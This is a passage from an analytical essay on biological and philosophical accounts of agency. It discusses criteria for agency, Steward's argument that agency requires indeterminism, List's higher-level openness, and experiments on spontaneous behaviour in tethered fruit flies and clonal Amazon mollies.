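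The third condition is *normativity*. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her own tremors, but the tremors are not actions, because they are not guided by any goal or standard of hers. A norm is something a system can fail to meet. A cell can fail to keep its chemistry within the limits it needs to survive, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the norm come from the system's own organisation, not from an observer's judgement of how well it is doing.

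They apply the three conditions to several cases. The thermostat in the table below is not one of them, but what they say about clocks and robots makes it fairly clear how they would classify it.

| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Only if an observer first picks it out as a system | No |
| Cell absorbing something useful by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes |
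| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat changes how a room behaves by switching the heating on and off. But the householder set the standard of 20 degrees, and if the boiler breaks and the room freezes, nothing goes wrong for the thermostat. A bacterium, by contrast, starves if it keeps swimming the wrong way.

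A cell appears twice in the table, with different results, because something is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction with its environment. The same bacterium acts when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane. Treating each interaction separately helps distinguish an agent's actions from the other things that happen to it, such as the climber's hand opening, a problem the bare definition left unsolved.

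Hurricanes are harder to exclude on this account than on Farnsworth's. A hurricane's processes depend on one another, and each would die away without the others. Faster winds also draw more heat from the sea, which keeps the winds going, so one could argue that the storm sustains itself by regulating its exchange with the sea. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of how agents change the terms of an interaction is incomplete. Their best answer is probably that an agent must compensate when something threatens it, as a bacterium does by changing direction more often in worsening water. A hurricane that drifts over cold water just weakens.

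On this account, being alive is enough for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions with the world. Life is not required, though, because an agent's self-sustaining network could in principle consist of habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions.

### The whole organism as a cause

*Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) requires the most of an agent. The paper aims to show that an organism as a whole can cause things, in a way consistent with physics. It considers three threats to this idea. When a dog crosses a field, the smells and sounds around it might cause every step. Potter and Mitchell call this external determinism, and it amounts to what this report calls external determination. Or the real cause might be a circuit in the dog's brain rather than the dog as a whole. Or the particles that make up the dog and its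 surroundings might cause everything it does.

The bare definition addresses only the first threat, external determinism. Once the turnspit is wound up, its surroundings no longer determine its behaviour, but the second threat still applies because its spring or falling weight accounts for everything it does.

Two of Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria serve mainly to rule out external determinism. The first, *thermodynamic autonomy*, means that a boundary, such as a membrane or skin, keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings, so that not every outside change gets in. What gets in may be only a signal. For example, a receptor in a cell membrane can change shape when it meets a chemical outside, which affects what happens inside the cell without the chemical entering. A boundary is not enough, because what gets through might still determine the response. The system therefore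 also needs *endogenous activity*, which starts inside it and which outside stimuli adjust but do not set off. Potter and Mitchell cite brain scans in which a task adds only one or two per cent to the existing activity in the relevant areas.

Three criteria help against reducing an agent to its parts. *Persistence* requires a system to last long enough to have effects. An organism lasts by replacing its own material, so what persists is a pattern of the whole, unlike a rock, which lasts because it is hard. *Holistic integration* means that the parts depend on each other so much that the system's behaviour can't be credited to any one of them. For example, a bacterium finds food through a chain from receptor to flagellum, the whip-like tail that moves it, and the state of the cell's metabolism changes how that chain responds to the same chemical. The short chain described in textbooks looks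 self-sufficient only to an experimenter who holds the metabolism constant. *Agent-level normativity* addresses the suggestion that beliefs and desires, rather than the agent, cause its actions. Potter and Mitchell reply that only a whole agent can have a belief or a desire, and that things are good or bad for the whole organism because natural selection acts on whether the whole organism survives and reproduces.

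The other three address reduction to microphysics. *Low-level indeterminacy* means that a system's exact physical state does not fix its next state. Potter and Mitchell consider this necessary for agency but not sufficient, and whether it is necessary depends on whether agency is compatible with determinism. *Multiple realisability* means that different microscopic arrangements can have the same effect. Suppose a neuron fires if it receives at least ten signals within a few milliseconds. If it receives exactly ten, swapping some for others makes no difference, but removing one stops it from firing. It therefore seems right to say that the number of signals, not their exact arrangement, caused the neuron to fire.

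*Historicity*, the last of the eight, is about why a system responds as it does. A food molecule triggers the bacterium's response, but the bacterium responds that way because its ancestors did better when they swam towards food. Potter and Mitchell take this history to be what the molecule means to the bacterium. They think an account of the bacterium's physical state at one instant leaves the history out and so misses part of the cause.

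A reductionist can answer the argument from multiple realisability. Someone who tracked every ion would also correctly predict that the neuron fires, without counting signals. The example shows that the higher-level description gives the better explanation, but not that the lower-level description leaves anything undetermined. This is presumably why Potter and Mitchell want indeterminacy as well.

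### The strengthened definition

These accounts differ greatly in what they require, but they all add the strengthened definition's two conditions, that the behaviour must originate in the system itself and that it must serve the system's own goals.

Behaviour "originates in the system itself" when it comes from activity that the system as a whole sustains and regulates. An internal immediate cause is not enough, or the turnspit would meet the condition. The definition also rules out the atom's decay, which nothing regulates, and the die's spin, which is left over from the throw. A standard of success is "the system's own" when it comes from the system's organisation or history, not merely from a designer or observer.

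Either condition can be met without the other. The Parkinson's tremor originates in the person but serves no goal of hers. Warmth serves the kitten's own goal of staying alive, but the mother provides it. Similarly, a patient under anaesthetic benefits from an operation that the surgeon performs.

An animal that always headed for food, like the program in the grid experiment, would be a harder case for the strengthened definition. It would fail the bare definition, and therefore the strengthened one, even though the goal was its own. Real organisms don't seem to behave this way, because even a bacterium's response to food depends on the state of its metabolism. But if someone found an animal that never got full or tired, it would be more sensible to doubt the definition than to deny that the animal was looking for food.

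The accounts also disagree about where an agent's goals come from. Barandiaran and colleagues derive them from what the system needs to keep going now, whereas Potter and Mitchell bring in evolution and learning. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. This behaviour is hard to explain on the first view because it doesn't help to maintain the animal, but easy to explain on the second because it leaves offspring. A cell that chemists assembled from scratch would be a problem for the second view. It could maintain itself from the start, and so have goals on the first view, but it would have no ancestors to give its responses a meaning. Under the strengthened definition, goals can come from either source.

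Another disagreement is about chance. Farnsworth says agency requires a non-random process and describes the control systems of simple cells as determinate machines, while Potter and Mitchell say agency requires indeterminacy at the lowest level. These views conflict over whether an organism in a fully deterministic world could be an agent. Both requirements could still be met at once, since an orderly process could run on slightly random parts.

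Biologists also disagree about whether an agent has to act on the outside world. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) count a cell's internal upkeep as agency, including its metabolism and the repair of its membrane. They note that the philosopher Álvaro Moreno and his colleagues count only processes that manage the cell's relations with its environment. The bare definition requires interaction, so the strengthened definition excludes internal upkeep, as Moreno does.

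The strengthened definition does not require a mind. Moss (2024) points out in *Concepts of Agency* that a concept of agency can involve norms but not intentions, which places it between Okasha's minimal and intentional agents. The strengthened definition is one such concept.

### Whether biology needs the concept

Some biologists and philosophers think even this much is a mistake. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that the concept of agency adds nothing that experiments could test. On their view, it has nothing left to explain, because natural selection explains why organisms behave as if they had goals, and ordinary mechanisms, including complicated feedback between different levels of the body, explain how they do it.

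In one of their examples, biologists explain how a wound heals by tracing the signals that lead from clotting to inflammation to new skin, and they can block one of those signals to see whether healing stops. They cannot remove an animal's agency to see whether the wound still heals. The claim that the whole organism is the cause is equally hard to test, because nobody can interfere with a whole organism without interfering with its parts. Biologists often find that one part is mostly responsible for something an organism does. In mammals, for example, a small group of neurons largely controls the daily cycle of sleep and waking.

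DiFrisco and Gawne also object that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. Most organisms stay close to the ground, and if you lift one up it tends to come down again, but that doesn't make being near the ground its goal. They think only natural selection can determine which outcomes count as goals, except in humans and perhaps a few other animals that can represent goals in their minds.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha says that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity", the ability to respond to the same stimulus in different ways. This is a fair criticism of the bare definition, which is nearly the same as plasticity. If a system can behave differently in the same surroundings because its internal state is different, it is plastic and its surroundings do not fix what it does. The criticism does not apply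 to the strengthened definition. The toggle from the light-and-coin example is plastic, because it responds to heads in two different ways, but it does not meet the strengthened definition because it has no goals.

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticised work by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh. In 2022, these three had argued that agency could fill gaps in gene-centred explanations of how traits develop, how organisms inherit them and where new ones come from. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. Sultan has since told Quanta Magazine that the critics misunderstood the proposal. She says that agency in this sense is a physical outcome of natural processes and involves no conscious desire or intention, and that its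 presence across the living world is a testable hypothesis.

The science writer Philip Ball also thinks that the critics' target was too broad. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, he agrees that it would take strong evidence to show that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency. That is a good reason to separate the claim that agency explains things that mechanisms and selection cannot from the claim that some things are agents and others are not.

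DiFrisco and Gawne have the stronger argument about the first claim, at least for now. Even the sympathetic essay in Quanta Magazine concedes that no proper theory of agency yet exists to guide research, and Potter says there that the main task is developing ways to measure agency's different dimensions. Fulda, who takes the idea seriously, requires in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that agency be indispensable to explanation, which the critics deny it is.

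The strengthened definition needs only the second claim. "Predator" is a useful word for sorting animals, though no animal catches its prey with an extra power of predation. Similarly, one can call a bacterium an agent and use biochemistry and natural selection to explain how it became one. There would still have to be a way to find out whether a goal is the system's own, but selection, which the critics accept, is one such way.

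Kevin Mitchell, Potter's co-author, is wary of definitions for another reason. He told Quanta Magazine that people often treat a definition as a fixed set of criteria for sorting things "in an all-or-none fashion", and that agency is not an all-or-none phenomenon. Potter and Mitchell had already described their eight criteria as dimensions along which organisms vary, and Farnsworth's levels of will-nestedness also allow for degrees.

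DiFrisco and Gawne distrust talk of degrees of agency. Birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could already fly a little explains nothing. This is a good warning against finding a trace of agency in everything, but it doesn't show that agency is all or nothing. Some birds fly better than others, and there were probably animals that neither clearly flew nor merely glided. The strengthened definition can also allow for degrees. A bacterium with inherited standards has less influence over its goals than a rat that learns new ones, and a hurricane, as far as anyone can tell, has no goals.

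## Whether agency requires determinism to be false

Potter and Mitchell's disagreement with Farnsworth about chance is a recent version of an old dispute over whether anything could act in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The philosopher Helen Steward thinks nothing could. She also thinks it obvious that people, cows and spiders do act, so in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) she concludes that universal determinism is false.

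Philosophers who worry about determinism mostly worry that it would rule out free will or moral responsibility. Steward (2014) holds in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* that it would rule out all action, even scratching one's head. She calls this position agency incompatibilism.

### Steward's argument

Eagle, in *Book Note*, a review of the book, quotes the argument as Steward states it. In slightly different words, it goes:

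1. Under universal determinism, the future is not open.
2. If any animals move themselves, the future is open.
3. Some animals do move themselves.
4. So universal determinism is false.

An animal moves itself, in this sense, when it moves its body through its own actions. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Steward supports with the idea of settling. Some questions remain open until something happens that answers them. If you raise your arm at noon, you settle whether it goes up then. But according to Steward, you can settle a matter only if "it has not already been settled in advance of one's potential intervention". Under determinism, the state of the world a million years ago had already settled what your arm would do, so you would settle nothing at noon. If acting is settling, you would not act.

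Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, suggests a more exact definition that Steward might accept. An action at time t settles whether something is the case if and only if:

- the action, given the laws of nature, guarantees that it is the case or guarantees that it is not;
- nothing that existed before t, given the same laws, guarantees either answer.

If determinism is true, no action can meet the second condition, except perhaps one at the first moment of time.

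Steward accepts that causing something is compatible with determinism, and that wind would ripple a pond in a deterministic world. But things like wind and bricks are usually caused to cause what they do. A brick breaks a window because somebody threw it. Steward thinks that earlier events only influence an animal, which still has to turn that influence into movement. If something else wholly caused the animal to do so, that other thing would be the real source of the movement.

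Her condition requires only that it be open whether each particular action occurs. It doesn't require that a person with excellent reasons for doing one thing might have done the opposite. Your preferences may make it certain that you will go to Scotland for your holiday and not to the Isle of Wight, as long as it remains open whether you take each particular action along the way, such as getting up at a given moment to look for a suitcase.

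### Two ways of settling a question

Clarke is willing to grant that agents settle things when they act, but he objects that we also talk of settling where determinism would make no difference. Suppose someone knocks over the first of four dominoes. The fall of the third settles whether the fourth will fall, even though the fall of the first had already made this inevitable. Steward had anticipated the example and answered that the third domino does not settle the matter *at the time* it falls.

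Clarke replies by imagining that he reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to knowledgeable people and makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes. Until then, what he would believe was in one sense unsettled, because he had not made up his mind. In another sense, if determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the world had already settled it. The two claims are consistent, and Clarke sees no reason to think that our idea of agency involves the kind of settling that determinism excludes.

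Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, concedes that adding "at the time" does not help, because the same ambiguity comes back. She relies instead on evidence about people's actual concept of agency, including research on how infants come to distinguish animals from inanimate objects. She thinks this development leads to a concept of an agent as something that moves its body, has some kind of point of view, wants and perceives things, and settles some of its own movements in her strong sense. She treats this as an empirical claim and accepts that the evidence is not conclusive.

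Even if Steward is right about the concept of agency, it may not follow that anything fits it. Eagle compares agency with adaptation. Before Darwin, people's idea of a well-adapted animal included a designer. Biologists later found that no designer was needed, but they went on calling animals well adapted. Eagle expects that we would likewise go on calling animals agents if physicists found deterministic laws for every particle in their bodies. This seems right, because it is hard to imagine anyone concluding from such a discovery that dogs have never chased cats.

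Compatibilists think determinism leaves agency or free will intact, and Steward has a fair complaint against some of them. Karin Boxer proposes that you have the power to move at will if you move as and when you try to move. For Boxer, a successful try is the action itself, and trying is not an earlier mental event. In *Responses*, Steward (2013) objects that trying is itself something an agent does, so we still need to know whether the past could determine it. Applying Boxer's proposal to trying would not help, because it would say only that you have the power to try if you try whenever you try to try. Compatibilists therefore still have something to explain, but Steward admits that the objection does not show that the past could not determine a try.

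### Frankfurt's cases

Steward's second premise also implies that anyone who acts could have refrained. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against a related principle, that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. His counterexamples were about responsibility, but if they work, they also seem to describe people who act without any alternative. Fischer (2012) traces the idea to John Locke, who described a man who willingly stays in a room without knowing that it is locked.

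Steward (2021), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, discusses a modern version. Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton, and can trigger a mechanism in Jones's brain that would make him decide to. Black knows that Jones always blushes when he is about to consider voting for Bush, and will intervene if Jones blushes. Jones never considers Bush and votes for Clinton for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones seems fully responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted for Bush.

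One could reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have blushed. Fischer calls such slight alternatives "flickers" and objects that the possibility of an involuntary blush hardly makes Jones responsible. Many philosophers agree that a relevant alternative must be something Jones could freely have done to escape blame.

Steward's answer does not depend on blame. For Jones's vote to be his own action, he must have been able not to perform it, but he need not have been able to vote for Bush. If Black had intervened, there would still have been a vote for Clinton, but there is a good case for saying that it would have been Black's doing. So Jones's action was not inevitable, even though a vote for Clinton was.

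This is a good defence against Frankfurt, but it doesn't show that determinism is a threat, because a compatibilist can also say that Jones was able not to vote as he did. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held that you are able to do something, in the sense that matters, if you would do it if you chose to. That account is probably too broad. An obsessive who could never bring himself to try anything else might have succeeded if he had tried, yet we would not normally say he could have done otherwise.

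Frankfurt's cases don't show that determinism is compatible with agency either. Black contributes nothing to what Jones does, but in a deterministic world the earlier events that rule out Jones's alternatives also produce his vote. Someone who thinks that an agent must be the ultimate source of an action can accept Frankfurt's cases and still hold that agency requires determinism to be false.

### Whether physicists should have the last word

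Even readers who like Steward's premises may be uneasy about her conclusion, because physicists spend years testing their theories and it seems too easy to refute determinism by observing that a cow is an agent. Buckareff (2013), in *Helen Steward, A Metaphysics for Freedom*, describes how she handles a version of this complaint. According to the complaint, physics will settle whether determinism is true, but we already know that there are agents and no discovery in physics could change that, so agency cannot depend on determinism being false. Steward replies that even if physics might one day settle the question, it need not be the only thing that could. Anyone who assumes that *only* physics could settle it is already assuming that her argument fails. She says her argument gives us a very good reason to believe in indeterminism, though she does not call it a proof.

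Steward had already discussed this in *Moral Responsibility and the Irrelevance of Physics* (2008), a response to Fischer. He thought it absurd that our status as responsible people should depend on whether the laws of physics give certain events a probability of 100 per cent or 98 per cent. Steward agrees, but she points out that determinism is a claim about all the facts and all the laws, including those of biology and economics. Physicists could settle whether determinism is true only if physical laws alone determined how the world changes from one moment to the next, which she doubts. She is willing to accept that two worlds physically identical at some moment would be identical in every other way at that moment. It doesn't follow that physical laws alone determine what happens afterwards, and she finds it extraordinary to suppose that wars and stock market crashes result only from such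 laws.

The position is consistent, but it implies a rather bold claim about physics, even though the argument was supposed not to depend on physics. If a whole animal can affect its own particles in ways that physical laws do not cover, then predictions based on those laws should sometimes fail inside animals. A physicist could in principle look for such a failure. Nobody has found one, although nobody has tracked every particle in an animal.

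Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, thinks that Steward needs a stronger case that agency is incompatible with determinism. According to Steward's reply, Beebee questions the assumption that if earlier conditions and laws guarantee an outcome, they must also be its complete cause. Without that assumption, the state of the world last year could guarantee that a cow will turn left today, and the cow could still be one of the causes of its turning. The assumption seems to me the weakest point in Steward's argument, because earlier conditions may guarantee the turn through what the cow itself does.

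### Chance and control

Suppose, though, that Steward is right and determinism is false. A woman is deciding whether to go out, and everything about her up to the last instant is consistent with either choice. She goes, but if the world were rewound to that instant and run again, she might stay, and nothing about her beforehand would explain the difference. Her going out then starts to look like luck. Palmer (2025), in *Robert Kane, The Complex Tapestry of Free Will*, describes this as one of two central concerns about libertarian views, which hold that people sometimes act freely but could not if determinism were true.

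Steward tries to keep chance out of the reasoning. In one of her examples, Joe can move in with his girlfriend or stay in his miserable bedsit. His reasons all favour moving, and it is a good thing if they determine what he decides. But they don't determine when he decides, so his deciding at that particular moment can be undetermined without making him irrational. She adds that such clear cases are rare. On an ordinary afternoon she has reasons to finish her article, go swimming, ring her daughter or tidy up, and she has no exact ranking of them.

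Michael Garnett challenged this answer with a case in which timing matters. A madman called Singer will kill your family unless you press a button at exactly the moment he names. Your reasons now fix the time as well as the act, and it would be odd if your agency depended on there being a chance that you might freeze. Steward (2013), in her reply to Garnett in *Responses*, first says that you would still settle exactly how your finger moves. She then acknowledges that if your control over your body were perfect, Singer could dictate every detail of the movement too, and yet your pressing the button would surely still be an action.

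Her revised answer is that you would still have to concentrate and take care, and that your agency lies in preventing failure. If you instead strapped your finger to a machine that moved it correctly, the movement would not be your action. The contrast is convincing, but it doesn't seem to require indeterminism. Even in a deterministic world, it could be true that you would have missed the moment if your attention had slipped, and that with the machine your attention would have made no difference.

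Steward does not think random events in the brain could amount to control. She distinguishes two threats to agency. The past might fix the future, and the parts of an animal might fix what the whole animal does. Undetermined particles would remove only the first threat. To remove the second, the whole animal must be able to affect its own parts, which philosophers call top-down causation. When an animal dances, a huge number of neurons have to fire together at the right times. This looks like an enormous coincidence if we only list their earlier states, but the animal's trying to dance explains it. For Steward, the trying consists in the coordination of the parts rather than coming before it.

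This suggests an answer to the luck objection, which is that the organism as a whole makes the choice and the undetermined events only allow it to. Potter and Mitchell want indeterminacy for a similar reason. They ask what is left for the organism to do if the smallest physical events fix everything that happens.

Indeterminacy probably would not let an organism influence what happens either. Suppose that, given the complete physical state of a brain, the physical laws imply that a channel in one of its neurons has a 50 per cent chance of opening. If the organism cannot change that chance, whether the channel opens is still a matter of luck. If it can, the chance implied by the laws was wrong, and the organism's influence comes from a gap in the laws rather than from their being probabilistic. Steward accepts the gap, since she doubts that physical laws fix even the probabilities. But someone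 who accepts a gap in probabilistic laws could just as well accept one in laws that look deterministic.

Potter and Mitchell have not shown that low-level indeterminacy is necessary for agency. They worry about whether small-scale physics is complete, but complete probabilistic laws would raise that worry as much as complete deterministic ones. Their better answer is that an effect often depends on a pattern in the whole system rather than on its exact microscopic details, which can be true in a deterministic world. Random variation may well help an organism search for food, but an ordinary random-number generator with a fixed seed would often work as well.

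Their requirement would also make agency depend on unfinished science. Quantum mechanics is usually read as indeterministic, but some interpretations of it are deterministic, and nobody knows whether a final theory of physics would keep the indeterminism. Scientists also disagree about how much quantum events affect anything as large as an organism. A Geiger counter is designed to turn the decay of one atom into an audible click, but in warm, crowded tissue the effects of most such events probably cancel out. If agency required quantum events to influence behaviour, we could not yet be confident that a cow was an agent.

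### Fixed below, open above

List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, accepts that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise. He argues that more than one action can be possible for an agent even if only one future is physically possible.

Imagine that Rosa is in a restaurant, choosing between soup and salad. Call her psychological state A. It includes everything that the best psychological theory would mention about her and her situation: she is hungry, she likes both dishes about equally, and the waiter is standing at the table. Countless arrangements of particles would put her in state A. Take two of them, a1 and a2, which differ only in the positions of a few ions. The laws of physics are deterministic, and they lead from each arrangement to one outcome:

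a1 → Rosa orders soup

a2 → Rosa orders salad

Neither physical state has more than one future. But if all we specify is that Rosa is in state A, both orders are possible.

List makes this precise with a function, σ, that assigns to each physical state the psychological state it realises. Here σ(a1) = σ(a2) = A. He defines determinism as the claim that any two possible histories that are the same up to some time are the same ever after. The physical histories containing a1 and a2 are consistent with this, because they already differ before Rosa orders. Applying σ to every moment of both gives two psychological histories. If the earlier moments also match psychologically, these histories are identical up to and including A and then differ, so the psychological level is not deterministic even though the physical level is.

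The proviso matters because List's test covers the whole psychological past, not just the present state. If the counter that goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3 is recorded only as low or high, its next entry would be open in his sense only after the first entry, because any two successive entries determine the next one.

One objection is that this openness is only ignorance. Anyone who knew that Rosa was in a1 would know that she was going to order soup. On this view, salad was never possible, just as a die that has already landed under a cup can't show a different number when somebody lifts the cup.

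List replies that we should look to our best theory of agents to learn what is possible for an agent. Decision theory and psychology explain what people do by treating them as choosing among options, and fundamental physics does not describe options. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he calls this an indispensability argument. We accept beliefs and intentions as real because we cannot explain human behaviour without them, and he thinks we should accept alternative possibilities for the same reason. On this view, someone who knows that Rosa is in state A is not missing any psychological fact about her. List admits that future science could prove him wrong, but the same discoveries would threaten explanations of behaviour by beliefs and intentions.

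Some critics think an account of agency can't exclude physical facts so easily. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example involving an atomic slit to argue that physical details affect what an agent can do. A more everyday example is a man who has not yet noticed a tiny break in a nerve. He may be in the same psychological state as a healthy man, but he can't move his foot.

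List has a reasonable answer to the charge of mere ignorance, but I doubt that he can answer Steward. Before Rosa spoke, she was in a1, and a1 together with the laws guaranteed that she would order soup. Steward would say that Rosa therefore settled nothing. List does show that "open" has more than one respectable meaning. Eagle makes a related point when he grants Steward's first premise in some sense of "open" but doubts that it is the sense we normally care about. Steward's argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "open". If it means open at the psychological level, the first premise may be false, and if it means open at the physical level, Clarke disputes the second.

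Openness at a higher level does not make something an agent, since a rough description of a tumbling die also leaves its result open, even though the physical details fix it. *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2011) describes free will as requiring choices that the agent intentionally endorses, "not just indeterministically picked".

### The bare definition in a deterministic world

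The bare definition requires only that the environment alone does not fix what a system does. It doesn't require settling in Steward's sense or openness in List's. Suppose the world is deterministic and two rats are in identical cages, each with a lever that delivers food. One rat ate an hour ago and the other has eaten nothing all day. The record starts when the cage doors close. The hungry rat presses the lever and the other goes to sleep. Each rat's internal state and surroundings together fix what it does, but the surroundings alone do not, since they are the same for both. External determination can therefore be false even if universal determinism is true.

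Steward might object that the record should start much earlier. If determinism is true and the record starts before the rats were born, the state of the world at that time fixes everything they will ever do. But a rat has no surroundings before it exists, so a test of whether its surroundings fix its behaviour has to start once it exists.

The strengthened definition is also compatible with determinism, because it requires behaviour to come from activity that the system as a whole sustains and regulates. It does not require the system to be the ultimate source of everything it does. Steward would no doubt find this too weak. But a biologist can test whether surroundings fix an animal's behaviour by keeping the surroundings the same and changing how hungry the animal is. The hungry rat would press the lever whether or not the laws governing its particles were deterministic.

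## Animals and simpler organisms

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes claimed that animals have no reason, and that nature acts in them according to the arrangement of their organs. He compared them to a clock, which consists only of wheels and springs but keeps time better than a person can. He thought reason was an all-purpose tool, whereas organs need a particular arrangement for each action. This, in his view, explained why an animal can do some things better than people but do many others badly.

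A clock doesn't react to its surroundings, so Descartes' comparison of animals to clocks doesn't imply that animals merely react to theirs. Like the alarm clock in the empty room, a clock meets the bare definition. Another of his comparisons comes closer to external determination. In the *Treatise on Man* he compared the nerves of a living body to the pipes that worked the statues in royal gardens. When visitors stepped on certain tiles, water pressure made a bathing Diana hide in the reeds or sent Neptune forward with his trident. If animals were like these statues, their surroundings would fix what they do.

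The statue is closer to how many later scientists thought about behaviour. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, complain that biologists call almost anything an animal does a "response", as if there must have been a stimulus. They use the term "robot hypothesis" for the underlying view that the brain turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules and that any variation left over is noise.

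In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), the behaviourist B. F. Skinner distinguished *elicited* behaviour, which an identifiable stimulus brings about, from *emitted* behaviour, which has no such trigger. Food in a dog's mouth elicits saliva. A rat in a box will press a lever now and then without any apparent prompt, and if food follows, it will press more often. Emitted behaviour may still have a cause; Skinner meant only that we can't find what starts it in the surroundings. He also thought that past rewards and punishments, which come from the surroundings too, largely explain which behaviour an animal emits. So if we include everything that has happened to the rat since birth, its behaviour may depend on its surroundings much more than his distinction seems to suggest.

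### Flies with nothing to look at

Researchers can test whether an animal emits behaviour by keeping its surroundings constant and seeing whether its behaviour stays constant too. Maye and colleagues did this with fruit flies. They glued each fly by the head and thorax to a copper hook and suspended it in a white cylinder, 58 millimetres across and evenly lit from behind. The fly could beat its wings but not go anywhere. A free fly changes direction in sudden jerks, and a tethered one produces the same jerks as short bursts of turning force, which a sensor recorded.

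Thirteen flies each flew for 30 minutes in a blank cylinder, where nothing they did changed what they saw. Two other groups of thirteen could rotate the cylinder by turning. One group saw a single black stripe and the other saw an even pattern. The flies in the blank cylinder kept turning, and their turning force varied across its whole range while the scene stayed the same.

This is enough to show that the stimuli present at each moment did not fix what the flies did, unless some stimulus escaped the experimenters. Sounds were the main thing they did not control, though they saw no reason to think that any sounds were related to the turns. The next question was where the variation came from, and they compared the intervals between turns with several kinds of noise:

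- In a Poisson process, a turn is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. The flies had too many long intervals for that.
- In a Cox process, the rate of turning itself drifts at random. This reproduced the long intervals but not their order. When the researchers shuffled each fly's intervals, the shuffled sequences rarely had the same structure as the original, so earlier turns seem to have influenced later ones.
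- A cascade of random processes, each driving the next, can have something like a memory. But its correlations over long stretches of time were still weaker than those of the flies.

Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each recording to forecast the rest. The forecasts improved when the researchers allowed for nonlinearity, roughly meaning that the same small change can have a large effect in one state and almost none in another. The improvement was slight for the intervals and clearer for the raw record of turning force. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", an unstable process that produces turns, with some added noise.

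They say this process may well be deterministic but would still be unpredictable in practice, because tiny differences in its starting state soon become large. They infer from this that even flies are genuinely spontaneous. That may be a fair use of the word, but instability alone doesn't bring the fly any closer to agency, since a hurricane is unstable too.

The fly meets the bare definition whether noise or an initiator drives it, since even purely random turning would qualify. The difference matters for the strengthened definition, which requires behaviour to come from activity that the animal sustains and regulates. A statistical pattern is only indirect evidence of regulation, and interfering with the brain is a better test. Maye and colleagues cite an experiment in which inhibiting neurons in the ellipsoid body, a structure in the fly's brain, changed the pattern of timing in its walking.

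They also give a reason an animal might regulate how variable its behaviour is. A male house fly chasing a female copies her turns about 30 milliseconds later, and models that simply turn inputs into outputs reproduce his flight very well. If the female's turns were as predictable as his, he could take a short cut and catch her. He therefore benefits from letting his surroundings guide almost everything he does, while she benefits from being less predictable. Both can still count as agents under the bare definition, because it excludes only behaviour that is fully fixed by surroundings.

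Even behaviour known for being automatic, such as insects' movement towards light, varies. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) put fruit flies in a T-shaped maze with one bright arm and one dark arm, and about 30 per cent walked into the dark arm. Steymans and colleagues attribute such choices both to lasting differences between flies and to spontaneity within each fly.

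### Fish with the same genes

Lasting differences between animals usually come from their genes, their upbringing or both. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tried to remove both sources. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish that gives birth to clones of itself.

The experiment used 96 newborn fish, of which two died before testing. One group of 31 lived in separate compartments from birth. Another 31 first spent seven days in groups of four, and the remaining 32 spent 28 days in groups. At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in a shallow round tank four times, and a camera measured how far it went in five minutes. About 30 per cent of the variation in distance came from consistent differences between individuals, a share that biologists call repeatability, even though the isolated fish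 should have been as alike as fish can be. Living in a group early in life did not detectably change this share.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, looked for when the differences begin. They moved newborn mollies into identical tanks and photographed them every three seconds, eleven hours a day, for ten weeks, obtaining complete records for 26 fish. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65, and fish that were fast in the first week tended to stay fast through the tenth. This suggests that something before birth made the fish different, though the researchers say the hours between birth and the move could also have caused this.

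They found no sign that it mattered which mother a fish had. *Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, has since found that it did, at least for speed. It followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. Some of the mollies lived in water that carried the scent of a predator, which the researchers fed another fish twice a week. The scent made mollies swim a little more slowly and stay nearer their shelter, but it did not change how much they differed from one another. The table shows what accounted for the variation.

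| Share of variation due to | Swimming speed | Time near shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Which mother the fish had | 66% | 2% |
| Which fish it was | 6% | 27% |
| Changes within the same fish | 28% | 71% |

Gallagher and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that the earlier study had too few fish and mothers to separate the two influences. A mother's speed did not predict her offspring's, so the cause may be something like the hormones or nutrients she passed on.

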